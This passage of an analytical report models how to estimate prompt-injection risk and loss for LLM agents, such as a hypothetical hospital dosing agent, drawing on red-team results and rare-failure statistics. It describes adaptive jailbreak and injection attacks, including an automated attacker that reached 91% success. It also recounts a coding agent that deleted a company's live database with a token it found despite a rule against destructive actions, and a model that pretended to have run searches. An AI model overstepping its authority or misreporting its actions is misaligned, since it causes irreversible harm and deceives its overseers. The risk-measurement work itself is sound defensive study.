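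In every row, the formula predicts more success than the testers measured, most likely because attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. Many of the successes therefore come in scenarios where the attacker has already succeeded. In tests of Opus 5 on a graphical interface, for example, the attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios and succeeded five times, all in one scenario. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the five successes would probably have been spread across four or five scenarios.

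A simple case shows how large the error can be. Suppose half of all targets never fail, and the other half fail on 10% of attempts. The average rate is 5% per attempt. For 25 attempts on one target, the formula gives

1 − 0.95²⁵ = 72%

But only half of the targets can fail at all, and each of those fails at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. The true figure for a target picked at random is

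½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.9²⁵) = 46%

| Attempts on one target | Formula with the 5% average | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 25 | 72% | 46% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The two columns agree for one attempt and differ after that. The true rate cannot exceed 50%, however many attempts the attacker makes. If the chance of success on each target stays fixed and attempts are independent, putting the average chance into the formula can overstate the average success rate over several attempts but never understate it. This is because each further attempt on a weak target adds less than the one before, since the attacker has probably succeeded there already.

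Even the 46% average is not the risk for any actual target. An organisation that runs one of these systems faces either a 0% or a 93% chance that at least one of 25 attempts will succeed, and it cannot tell which from the average.

The 0.5% attack success rate against the dosing agent could be an average of this kind. Suppose the hospital measured it across many patient records, and the agent is vulnerable only when a record has an unusual layout. If one record in 100 has that layout and attacks on those records work half the time, the average is still 0.5%, but the expected loss depends on how the attacker chooses records.

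| How the ten attempts are spread | S | Dosing agent's expected loss per year | Higher-ranked system |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one record, picked at random | 1.0% | about $10,000 | Shop assistant |
| Each on a new record, picked at random | 4.9% | about $49,000 | Dosing agent |
| All on a record known to have the weak layout | 99.9% | about $1 million | Dosing agent |

The same measured average can therefore go with expected losses that differ a hundredfold, and either of the two systems could rank above the other. A tester can narrow this range by reporting the results and number of tries for each scenario. The hospital also has to ask whether an attacker could find out which records are weak.

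Independence can also fail in the opposite direction, if an attacker learns from each refusal. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, found that nearly all confirmed jailbreaks in its tests came from an attacking model that rewrote its request after a refusal. Fixed tricks, such as putting a request into code or framing it as role play, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. The rewriting usually worked within the first one or two steps, and further steps added little. A few failed rewrites may therefore mean that the attacker's goal is hard to achieve, in which case the formula would exaggerate the danger of a long campaign because it climbs steadily towards 100%.

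### How the rate depends on the attacker

When CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with existing attacks, the strongest succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for this model, using some of AgentDojo's office tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks held back for the test. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, so CAISI suggests that real attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of the target system.

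A similar change took place in Anthropic's coding tests, which use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with training. Each version of Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and the newer version had trained for longer on a wider range of attacks. All the results below are with thinking on.

| Model | Injection probes | Older attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
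| Opus 5 | Off | 2.68% of attempts, 27 of 40 scenarios | 90.93% of attempts, 40 of 40 scenarios |
| Opus 5 | On | 0.39%, 11 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | Off | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | On | 2.05%, 18 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |

The stronger attacker raised the attack success rate per attempt 34-fold for Opus 5 without probes. Opus 5 was more robust than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but less robust against the stronger one. An organisation that expects skilled attackers would therefore have chosen the wrong model if it had relied on the older result.

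How much the probes help depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Against the stronger attacker, they cut the attack success rate per attempt on Opus 5 from 91% to 18%, but with 200 attempts the attacker still succeeded in all 40 scenarios. If the hospital enters S for a campaign of 200 attempts, the probes make no measurable difference to the expected loss. They would help more if the hospital could also stop a campaign after a few attempts.

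Anthropic considers both versions of Shade tougher than most real attackers. Gray Swan trained them on the same scenarios they then attacked, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with each further attempt. Anthropic also warns that a fixed collection of known attacks can give false reassurance. Testing with an attacker like Shade probably gives a rate that is too high for the dosing agent, while testing with a fixed collection may give one that is too low. A hospital can run the calculation with both rates and see whether the ranking changes.

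### Which system the rate describes

A result reported for one model may come partly from another. Fable 5.1 has filters that block certain requests, mostly about cybersecurity and biology, and can pass them to an older model. In the coding test with the older attacker, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic attributes nearly all of Fable 5.1's poor result to the older model, though the filters sorted the requests, so the two groups may also have differed in difficulty. For someone buying the whole service, the combined rate of 9.26% is the relevant figure if their requests trigger the filters about as often. An agent that adjusts infusion pumps might trigger them less, or trigger the biology filter more.

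Test settings can also be wrong. Gray Swan found that runs it had labelled "without thinking" in earlier Anthropic reports had used thinking, because a default had changed. Anthropic corrected the figures in September.

A benchmark can change while keeping the same name. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that the 2.0% Schneier on Security gave for Opus 5 within 15 attempts comes from the July 2026 version of Gray Swan's injection benchmark, which had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. In the September version, which had about 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios, the figure was 4.8%. Gray Swan had also begun to test Claude models with their blocking filters on, so the larger collection may not explain the whole increase. Comparing Fable 5.1's September figure of 1.0% with Opus 5's July figure would show an improvement of 1.0 percentage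 point, while the September figures for both models show an improvement of 3.8 points.

In Anthropic's own browser test, by contrast, the attack success rate without safeguards fell. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a July rate of 3.7% for Opus 5 without safeguards and zero in 129 scenarios with them. In September, on 110 scenarios, the rate was 2.09% without safeguards and again zero with them.

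An attack success rate of zero depends on the attacks tried as well as on the model. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon in *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of business tasks from the security company PromptArmor, which knew of no other benchmark where they had. Gray Swan's tracker is now a second such benchmark, with a 2.5% success rate against the same model. The number of tests needed to support a claim that a failure is rare is a separate sampling problem.

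Results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, ten weeks after the report on Fable 5.1. A newer version is not always more robust. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as observing "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in both GPT-6.2 models, and the company then adjusted what the models refuse. If the dosing agent's supplier replaces the underlying model, the hospital's 0.5% figure is untested for the new model until someone repeats the test.

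### How often attackers try

None of these tests measures A, the number of campaigns a year. Every case in a laboratory test includes an attack, and Anthropic chose its browser scenarios so that the model would always come across the attack. The results show what happens once an attacker tries, so A has to be estimated from another source.

Practitioners' views on prompt injection conflict with the public record of incidents. On 4 August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published the third version of its Top 10 list of risks for applications built on LLMs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year in a row, but it would not have made the list if OWASP had ranked the risks by recorded incidents alone.

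OWASP attributes the difference to defensive effort: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the database count understates a risk that well-run teams already spend money to defend against.

The explanation is plausible, but the incident count cannot confirm it, because few incidents would be recorded whether strong defences usually stopped the attacks or few attackers tried them. The count may also be low because prompt injection is a way of causing other harms, including the disclosure of sensitive information, so whoever records an incident may file it under the harm instead of the method. Sensitive information disclosure came second on the OWASP list, and practitioners' views on it agreed closely with recorded incidents.

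The practitioners' ranking is not an estimate of A either. People who rank a risk first may be thinking of how often attacks come, how much damage they could do or how hard they are to prevent. Incident records include failures that involve no attacker. For example, misinformation, where a model produces a believable falsehood, is among the leading risks by number of incidents, and it can happen without an attacker.

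If OWASP is right, a hospital should be careful about using the public record to estimate its own risk. A low count that results from other organisations' defences is a poor guide for a hospital without the same defences, because its S would be higher than theirs even if attackers tried equally often.

A hospital's own records have a related limit, because a count of violations gives only the product of A and S. In the worked example, 20 campaigns a year with a 4.9% success rate produce about one unauthorised dose change a year, as would two campaigns with a 49% rate or 200 with a 0.49% rate. The product is enough to calculate this year's expected loss. To predict how much a more robust model would reduce that loss, the hospital also needs to know S, because a success rate of 49% can fall much further than one of 0.49%.

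Logs of blocked attempts would help to separate the two. If injection probes flag suspicious text in incoming letters, the hospital can count the flags, remove the false alarms and group attempts that seem to come from one source. The count will omit attacks that the probes miss.

A supplier and its customers can also count campaigns differently. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes and can compromise every agent that summarises it. A company with one of those inboxes faces one campaign, while the agent's supplier faces a thousand potential violations from the same attacker's email. Those violations are unlikely to be independent, since an email that works on one copy of an agent will tend to work on others. A supplier ranking flaws across all its customers should therefore use a larger A than any one hospital would for the same flaw in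 the same month.

If the dosing agent faced 12 campaigns a year instead of 20, it would rank below the shop assistant. A hospital that has seen no attacks on its agent and has only a general ranking to go on could hardly tell which of those two rates to expect.

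## How well can testing measure a failure that is rare?

Suppose the hospital attacks the dosing agent 300 times in a test environment and never gets an unauthorised dose change. The observed success rate is zero, but 300 tests can't justify entering zero for p, which would make the expected loss zero and remove the agent from the list of problems. If the true rate were 0.5%, as in the worked example, there would still be a 22% chance that all 300 attacks failed.

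### What a clean test rules out

Call a test in which the attack works a failure. If every test has the same chance p of failure and the tests are independent, all n come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean tests the bound is 1%, because a system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such sets of 300 tests. The chance that the true rate is below 1% need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe before the tests. One failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

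Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many tests. A bound of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 tests without a failure, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a bound of one in a billion requires about three billion. Measuring a rare rate precisely takes even more tests than bounding it. According to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million tests.

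Drug-safety staff use the same rule for side effects that no patient had during a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can overstate how often such a side effect occurs. The rule gives the highest rate compatible with the data, which may be far above the actual rate.

The number of tests the hospital needs depends on the comparison it wants to make. With the other stipulated inputs unchanged, the dosing agent and the shop assistant tie when p is about 0.3%, so about 1,000 tests without a failure would let the hospital rank the dosing agent below the shop assistant with 95% confidence. If the hospital left the pump's limit and the nurse's check out of the calculation, the two would tie at 0.003%, and it would need about 100,000 such tests.

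### What the bound leaves out

The bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a system could fail on every input of one kind, and that kind could make up nearly all real use but almost never appear in the tests. A clean result therefore puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless there is some reason to think the test inputs resemble real ones. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. The prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But those users were mostly not attackers, so the prompts may resemble real attacks.

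Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model fails. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had one model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. When asked how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, the open model Phi-4 had an estimated one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer. For the most effective of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19%. A tester who sent the original question 300 times would almost certainly see no failures, while an attacker who tried all the rewordings would soon find one that often works. The 3/n bound does not cover an attacker who adapts, because later attempts are not a random sample of the inputs tested.

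Similar tests also provide less information than the same number of independent tests. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the hospital wrote its 300 attacks from 12 templates, with 25 attacks per template and a correlation of 0.1, they would provide as much information as about 88 independent tests. The bound would rise from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur treats calculating the bound from this smaller number as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly before reporting a bound.

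Testers can get realistic inputs by reusing real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next reply in conversations that users had held with earlier OpenAI models. The misbehaviour rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for a behaviour in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. They also note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

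If a hospital replayed old patient records through the dosing agent in the same way, it would mainly measure mistakes in ordinary use, because few if any of those records would contain an attack. To estimate p, the hospital has to add attacks to the records.

The hospital may also be looking for the wrong failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next run will show a kind of failure the testers have not yet seen. This bound is valid whenever the testers stop, whereas the 3/n bound assumes that they fixed the number of tests in advance. The paper's bound does not measure how much harm a new kind of failure would do.

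### How much a clean result should change a belief

Kaur measures the strength of a clean result with a *likelihood ratio*. Take an unsafe version of a system, with failure rate p_u, and a safer version with half that rate, p_s. The ratio compares how likely each version is to pass all n tests:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence for the safer version. Multiplying the pre-test odds that the system is unsafe by the ratio gives the post-test odds.

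AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, has 520 tests. A system that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of passing them all, and a system that fails 0.05% of the time has a 77% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, so for someone who started with even odds between the two systems, a perfect score would lower the probability that the system is the one with the 0.1% failure rate only from 50% to 44%.

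For any fixed number of tests, there is a failure rate below which a clean result provides too little evidence. Let τ be the likelihood ratio a decision-maker requires, r the safer system's rate as a fraction of the unsafe one's, and N the largest number of tests anyone can afford. The lowest rate at which a clean result can meet the standard is approximately

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N × (1 − r))

Kaur's main example sets N at 100,000 and both τ and r at 0.5. This gives a failure rate of 0.693 / 50,000, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is about one failure in 72,000 attempts. Below that rate, even 100,000 clean tests cannot halve the odds that the system is unsafe. For failures this rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

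The threshold is not very sensitive to these settings. Comparing the unsafe system with one that never fails would lower it only to about 7 × 10⁻⁶. A stricter standard would raise it. Kaur derives τ from how bad each kind of mistake is. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and safe and unsafe are equally likely before testing, τ should be 0.01, which raises the threshold for 100,000 tests to about 9 × 10⁻⁵. The 0.3% at which the two running cases tie is far above either figure, so testing can help to rank them.

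Kaur also compares finding no failures with finding exactly one. Which is stronger evidence depends on how many failures the unsafe system would be expected to produce. The table assumes 520 tests and even odds at the start.

| | Unsafe system fails 1% of the time, safer one 0.5% | Unsafe system fails 0.1% of the time, safer one 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures, unsafe and safer | 5.2 and 2.6 | 0.52 and 0.26 |
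| Likelihood ratio of a clean result | 0.073 | 0.77 |
| Probability that the system is unsafe after a clean result | 7% | 44% |
| Likelihood ratio of exactly one failure | 0.15 | 1.54 |
| Probability that the system is unsafe after exactly one failure | 13% | 61% |

If the unsafe system fails 1% of the time, it should fail about five times during testing, so a clean result is strong evidence that the tested system is not the unsafe one. At 0.1%, both systems will often pass every test, so a clean result means little. A single failure is then stronger evidence than a clean result, because the unsafe system is about one and a half times as likely as the safer one to fail exactly once. A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence at a rate of about 0.13%.

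The 1% case is easy to overinterpret, because exactly one failure there also favours the safer system, which should fail two or three times in 520 tests. The clean result favours that system more strongly, so the two results do not cancel out. One confirmed failure also proves that the failure is possible, which no number of clean tests can rule out.

The same reasoning explains why a high attack success rate does not by itself make a good test. Suppose a team of skilled attackers breaks into unsafe systems in 90% of campaigns and acceptable ones in 10%. If the team fails against a new system, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence at a failure rate of 0.1%. But if the team also broke into 90% of acceptable systems, its failure against the new system would not help show whether that system was unsafe or acceptable.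 These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

To use this method on the dosing agent, the hospital would need to count how often its testers break a version it knows to be vulnerable. It would also need to estimate how often they break an acceptable version, which is harder. If a tester adjusts each message to the last reply, a hundred messages in one campaign count as one trial. Treating them as a hundred independent trials would greatly overstate the evidence.

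### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in the test

A count of failures leaves out how close a model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that information to forecast risks in deployments much larger than the test. It starts with each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. The model's token probabilities show how likely a particular harmful response was, even if the model never gave that response during the test.

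Extreme value theory, the part of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests how the highest of these probabilities should grow as the number of queries increases. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the following relation should hold approximately:

log(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b

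The method fits a line, with parameters a and b, to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to queries too rare to appear there. On this scale, a straight line means that the exponent of the probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a factor of 1.5. The line then forecasts that one query in 10,000 has a probability above about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has a probability above about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%.

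To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model generate requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (about fiftyfold). Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of many different queries succeeds, which is closer to S, the success rate of a campaign. With 1,000 test queries, the average error of that forecast was about twentyfold.

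These errors are much larger than the 1.6-fold gap between the dosing agent and the shop assistant, so such a forecast could not determine which ranks higher. It could still help distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in a billion.

The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. The forecast also varies with the sample because it relies on only ten scores. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can word the same instructions in many ways.

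Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecasts can be badly wrong on real prompts. Using chatbot users' prompts labeled "toxic", they forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, in one example by 1.8 orders of magnitude, even though the larger set had only about eight times as many prompts as the test.

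They attribute such errors to three causes. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. If the true trend is curved, a straight-line forecast can be too high or too low. If the test lacks a rare, dangerous kind of input, such as an unusual record layout that makes the dosing agent vulnerable, the forecast will be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until the forecasts become accurate, which reduced the squared error about 60-fold in a test where the model had to keep a password secret. A hospital that rents its model could not usually do this, but the supplier could.

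A different approach, *importance sampling*, makes the failure more common and then corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues altered the internal activations of open models to produce unsafe versions, sampled responses from them and gave each harmful response a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to give a certain harmful response, that response counts as one thousandth of a failure. The average of these weights over all samples, with harmless responses counted as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate. About 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000, while ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many. Angell and colleagues then used these estimates to forecast the highest risk among unseen queries, which avoids relying on one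 fixed sentence.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated rates as low as one in a billion by retraining a copy of the model to produce the rare event. For events rarer than one in ten million on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates fell within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true rate, on average. Both methods need access to the model's weights, and both estimate the failure rate for a given input, not how often an attacker would find a worse input.

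In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the rate of rare responses in stages, for models available only over the internet. They keep the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, generate similar prompts and repeat. If one prompt in ten passes each of four stages, the rate is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long responses. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say the results should not be read as rates in real use. The method also needs a score that rises as failure approaches. A hospital could try the gap between the proposed and authorised infusion rates, but an injected instruction might move the dosing agent from a correct rate to a dangerous one in a single step.

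### What to enter for p after 300 clean tests

The hospital can enter the upper bound of 1%, a Bayesian estimate or a worst case.

A Bayesian estimate combines the test results with a *prior*, a description of what the hospital believed beforehand. A convenient prior works like a record of imaginary earlier tests, with a failures and b clean results. After k failures in n real tests, the estimate is

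p = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

If every rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely before testing, a and b are both 1, and the estimate is 1/302, or 0.33%. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, sets both to ½ and gives 0.5/301, or 0.17%. Williams and colleagues use the Jeffreys formula for misbehaviours that never appear in their samples. A hospital with evidence from similar agents can use a more informative prior. If that evidence suggests a rate of 0.5% and deserves as much weight as 200 tests, a is 1, b is 199, and the estimate is 1/500, or 0.2%.

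The worst case sets p to 100%, much as medical-device makers sometimes do with the probability of harm. The table shows the results of the dosing agent calculation for each value of p, with ten attempts per campaign and the other inputs unchanged. The shop assistant's expected loss is still $30,000.

| Choice | p | S | Dosing agent's expected loss per year | Higher-ranked system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
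| Observed rate | 0% | 0% | $0 | Shop assistant |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.17% | 1.6% | about $16,000 | Shop assistant |
| Bayesian, evidence from similar agents | 0.2% | 2.0% | about $20,000 | Shop assistant |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 0.33% | 3.3% | about $33,000 | Dosing agent |
| 95% upper bound | 1% | 9.6% | about $96,000 | Dosing agent |
| Worst case | 100% | 100% | $1 million | Dosing agent |

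The two standard priors rank the systems in opposite orders, even though both are meant to express ignorance. With only 300 tests and no failures, the prior still strongly influences the result.

A Bayesian estimate is best for ranking by expected loss, because expected loss is an average and the upper bound is deliberately high. Ranking by upper bounds would also push the least-tested systems to the top. After only 30 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the dosing agent's failure rate would be about 10%, and its expected loss would be more than $600,000. That would be a good reason to run more tests, but not evidence that the agent is dangerous. The upper bound is more useful for checking whether the ranking could change.

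Assuming the worst case makes sense if the hospital has no reason to think its tests resemble the attacks it will face, because a clean result then puts no limit on how often those attacks would succeed. If the tests are realistic, assuming the worst case ignores their results.

The Bayesian estimates fall on both sides of $30,000, so 300 tests are not enough to determine the order. If another 700 tests also found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would fall to 0.3%, and the dosing agent's expected loss at that bound would be just under $30,000. All three Bayesian estimates of the loss would be about $10,000 or less. The worst-case figure would still be $1 million, because it does not depend on the tests.

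## How bad is a violated objective in medical, industrial and incident-response systems?

The average loss per harmful event, C, is assumed to be $5 million for the dosing agent and $5 for the shop assistant. Real figures are hard to find. The experiments described below stop at a model's output or a simulated system, and the two cases of real damage were accidents with no attacker.

### What makes a wrong output expensive

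The harm from a wrong output depends largely on five properties of the system: what it is authorized to do, how many people or machines one action affects, how fast it acts, whether anyone can reverse the action, and whether anyone would notice the error.

All five played a part in an accident at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026) how Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database on 24 April. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

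Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and he did not know it could also be used to delete live data. The agent could therefore do much more than anyone at PocketOS intended. A rule against destructive operations in its instructions did not stop it. When estimating C, an analyst has to consider what every credential the agent can reach permits, as well as what the agent's task requires.

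The deletion took nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. By Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the outage lasted 30 hours.

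It took several days to find out how much of the damage could be reversed. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*, Railway later restored the data and widened its 48-hour delayed-deletion policy. A loss estimate made on the first day would have included three months of bookings, while a later one would have consisted mostly of the outage and the hours spent rebuilding records by hand.

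PocketOS found out quickly, but some attacks are harder to notice. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a study of prompt injection against LLM agents that control robots, found that in 12.5% of runs the agent completed both its assigned task and the attacker's. A monitor that only checks whether the assigned task is finished would miss such an attack. Late discovery makes the outcome worse when harm builds up over time. A pump running too fast for an hour delivers twelve times as much excess drug as one that a nurse stops after five minutes.

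The table compares the two running cases with an incident-response agent, an LLM agent that diagnoses and repairs faults in a company's computer systems.

| Property | Dosing agent | Shop assistant | Incident-response agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Sends infusion rates to a pump | Writes text | Changes live servers |
| Reach of one action | One patient | One reader | Possibly every customer of the service |
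| Speed | Minutes to hours, depending on the drug | Immediate | Seconds |
| Reversibility | Nobody can take the drug back out, though some drugs have antidotes | The retailer can apologise | Depends on backups the agent cannot reach |
| Chance that someone notices | Lower if the wrong rate looks ordinary | High, because the customer reads the reply | High if the service stops, low if the change only weakens security |

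### From a hazardous situation to an injury

A wrong dose does not always injure the patient, so ISO 14971 expresses the probability of harm as P₁ × P₂. P₁ is the probability that a *hazardous situation* occurs, in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. P₂ is the probability that this situation leads to harm.

For the dosing agent, the hazardous situation is a drug flowing into a patient's vein at the wrong rate. P₁ covers everything up to that point, including the attack's success and the failure of both controls, so it corresponds to S × F for each campaign. P₂ covers what happens in the patient's body and how staff respond, and is factored into C.

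Part of P₁ can enter through C as well, because "a wrong dose reached a patient" describes several hazardous situations, some much more dangerous than others. The average loss is then

C = Σⱼ wⱼ × Σₕ P₂(h | j) × Lₕ

Here wⱼ is the share of wrong doses that produce hazardous situation j, P₂(h | j) is the chance that this situation leads to outcome h, and Lₕ is the loss from that outcome.

The dosing agent's average loss of $5 million per wrong dose was based on a loss of $18.5 million from one wrong dose in four and $500,000 from each of the others. Suppose the $18.5 million loss is a death. One wrong dose in four would be fatal if half of all wrong doses involved a dangerous drug, such as a strong opioid, and half of those killed the patient. The table changes these two fractions one at a time and keeps A, S and F the same. The shop assistant's expected loss is still $30,000.

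| Assumption | Share involving a dangerous drug | Share of those that are fatal | C | Dosing agent's expected loss per year | Higher-ranked system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 50% | 50% | $5.0 million | about $49,000 | Dosing agent |
| The attacker always picks a dangerous drug | 100% | 50% | $9.5 million | about $93,000 | Dosing agent |
| Staff recognise and treat overdoses sooner | 50% | 10% | $1.4 million | about $14,000 | Shop assistant |

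The attacker's choice of drug nearly doubles the expected loss, and faster treatment is enough to make the shop assistant rank first. Neither change would affect the attack success rate.

The split can also cause double counting. If the P₁ in a manufacturer's risk file already accounts for the pump's dose limit, a hospital that multiplies that P₁ by F counts the limit twice.

FDA similarly judges the risk of a security vulnerability by its effect on the device's safety and essential performance, so a vulnerability does not necessarily raise a concern about patient harm. Under the agency's guidance, manufacturers should also assess the future impact of flaws that seem harmless now.

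### Two scales of harm

Organisations that cannot estimate losses in money often use bands. FDA's five-level scale comes from the 2007 edition of ISO 14971.

| Level | Harm to the patient |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort |
| Minor | Temporary injury or impairment that does not need professional medical treatment |
| Serious | Injury or impairment that needs professional medical treatment |
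| Critical | Permanent impairment or life-threatening injury |
| Catastrophic | Death |

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's 2012 system-safety standard, has four severity categories, which cover harm to people, environmental damage and financial loss. An event belongs in a category if it meets any one of that category's descriptions.

| Category | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
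| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
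| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

The same word can mean different things on the two scales. An overdose that causes permanent total disability is "critical" on the scale FDA quotes and "catastrophic" under the military standard. A company that collects ratings from its medical and industrial divisions therefore has to check which scale each division used.

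Both scales also have an open-ended top band, so one patient's death and an industrial accident that kills hundreds are both rated catastrophic. Neither scale adds up small harms. Each of the shop assistant's 6,000 offensive replies a year is rated negligible, and each would get the same rating if there were six million. A ranking across domains needs at least a rough count of people affected or dollars lost in addition to the band.

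### Medical systems

The two most detailed medical studies tested models that produce text and control no equipment. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) describes scripted conversations between simulated patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. In each of 12 scenarios, the attacker wanted the model to recommend an unsuitable substance. In the mildest, this was red ginseng for diabetes or high blood pressure. In one of the worst, it was thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

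The researchers added the attacker's instructions to the patient's third message. In the milder scenarios, the instructions used details of the patient's case to make the substance seem reasonable. In the most dangerous ones, they cited invented studies and guidelines. Each model went through each scenario three times with the injection and three times without, making 108 conversations of each kind. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the conversations with the injection (94%) and four of those without it. In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the bad advice persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

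Five clinicians sorted the scenarios into three levels of harm, considering the likely consequences, whether they were reversible and whether regulators advise against the treatment. The attack succeeded in all 27 conversations at the lowest level, 33 of 36 at the middle level and 42 of 45 at the highest. (The paper prints the last two figures the other way round, but its list has four scenarios at the middle level and five at the highest.)

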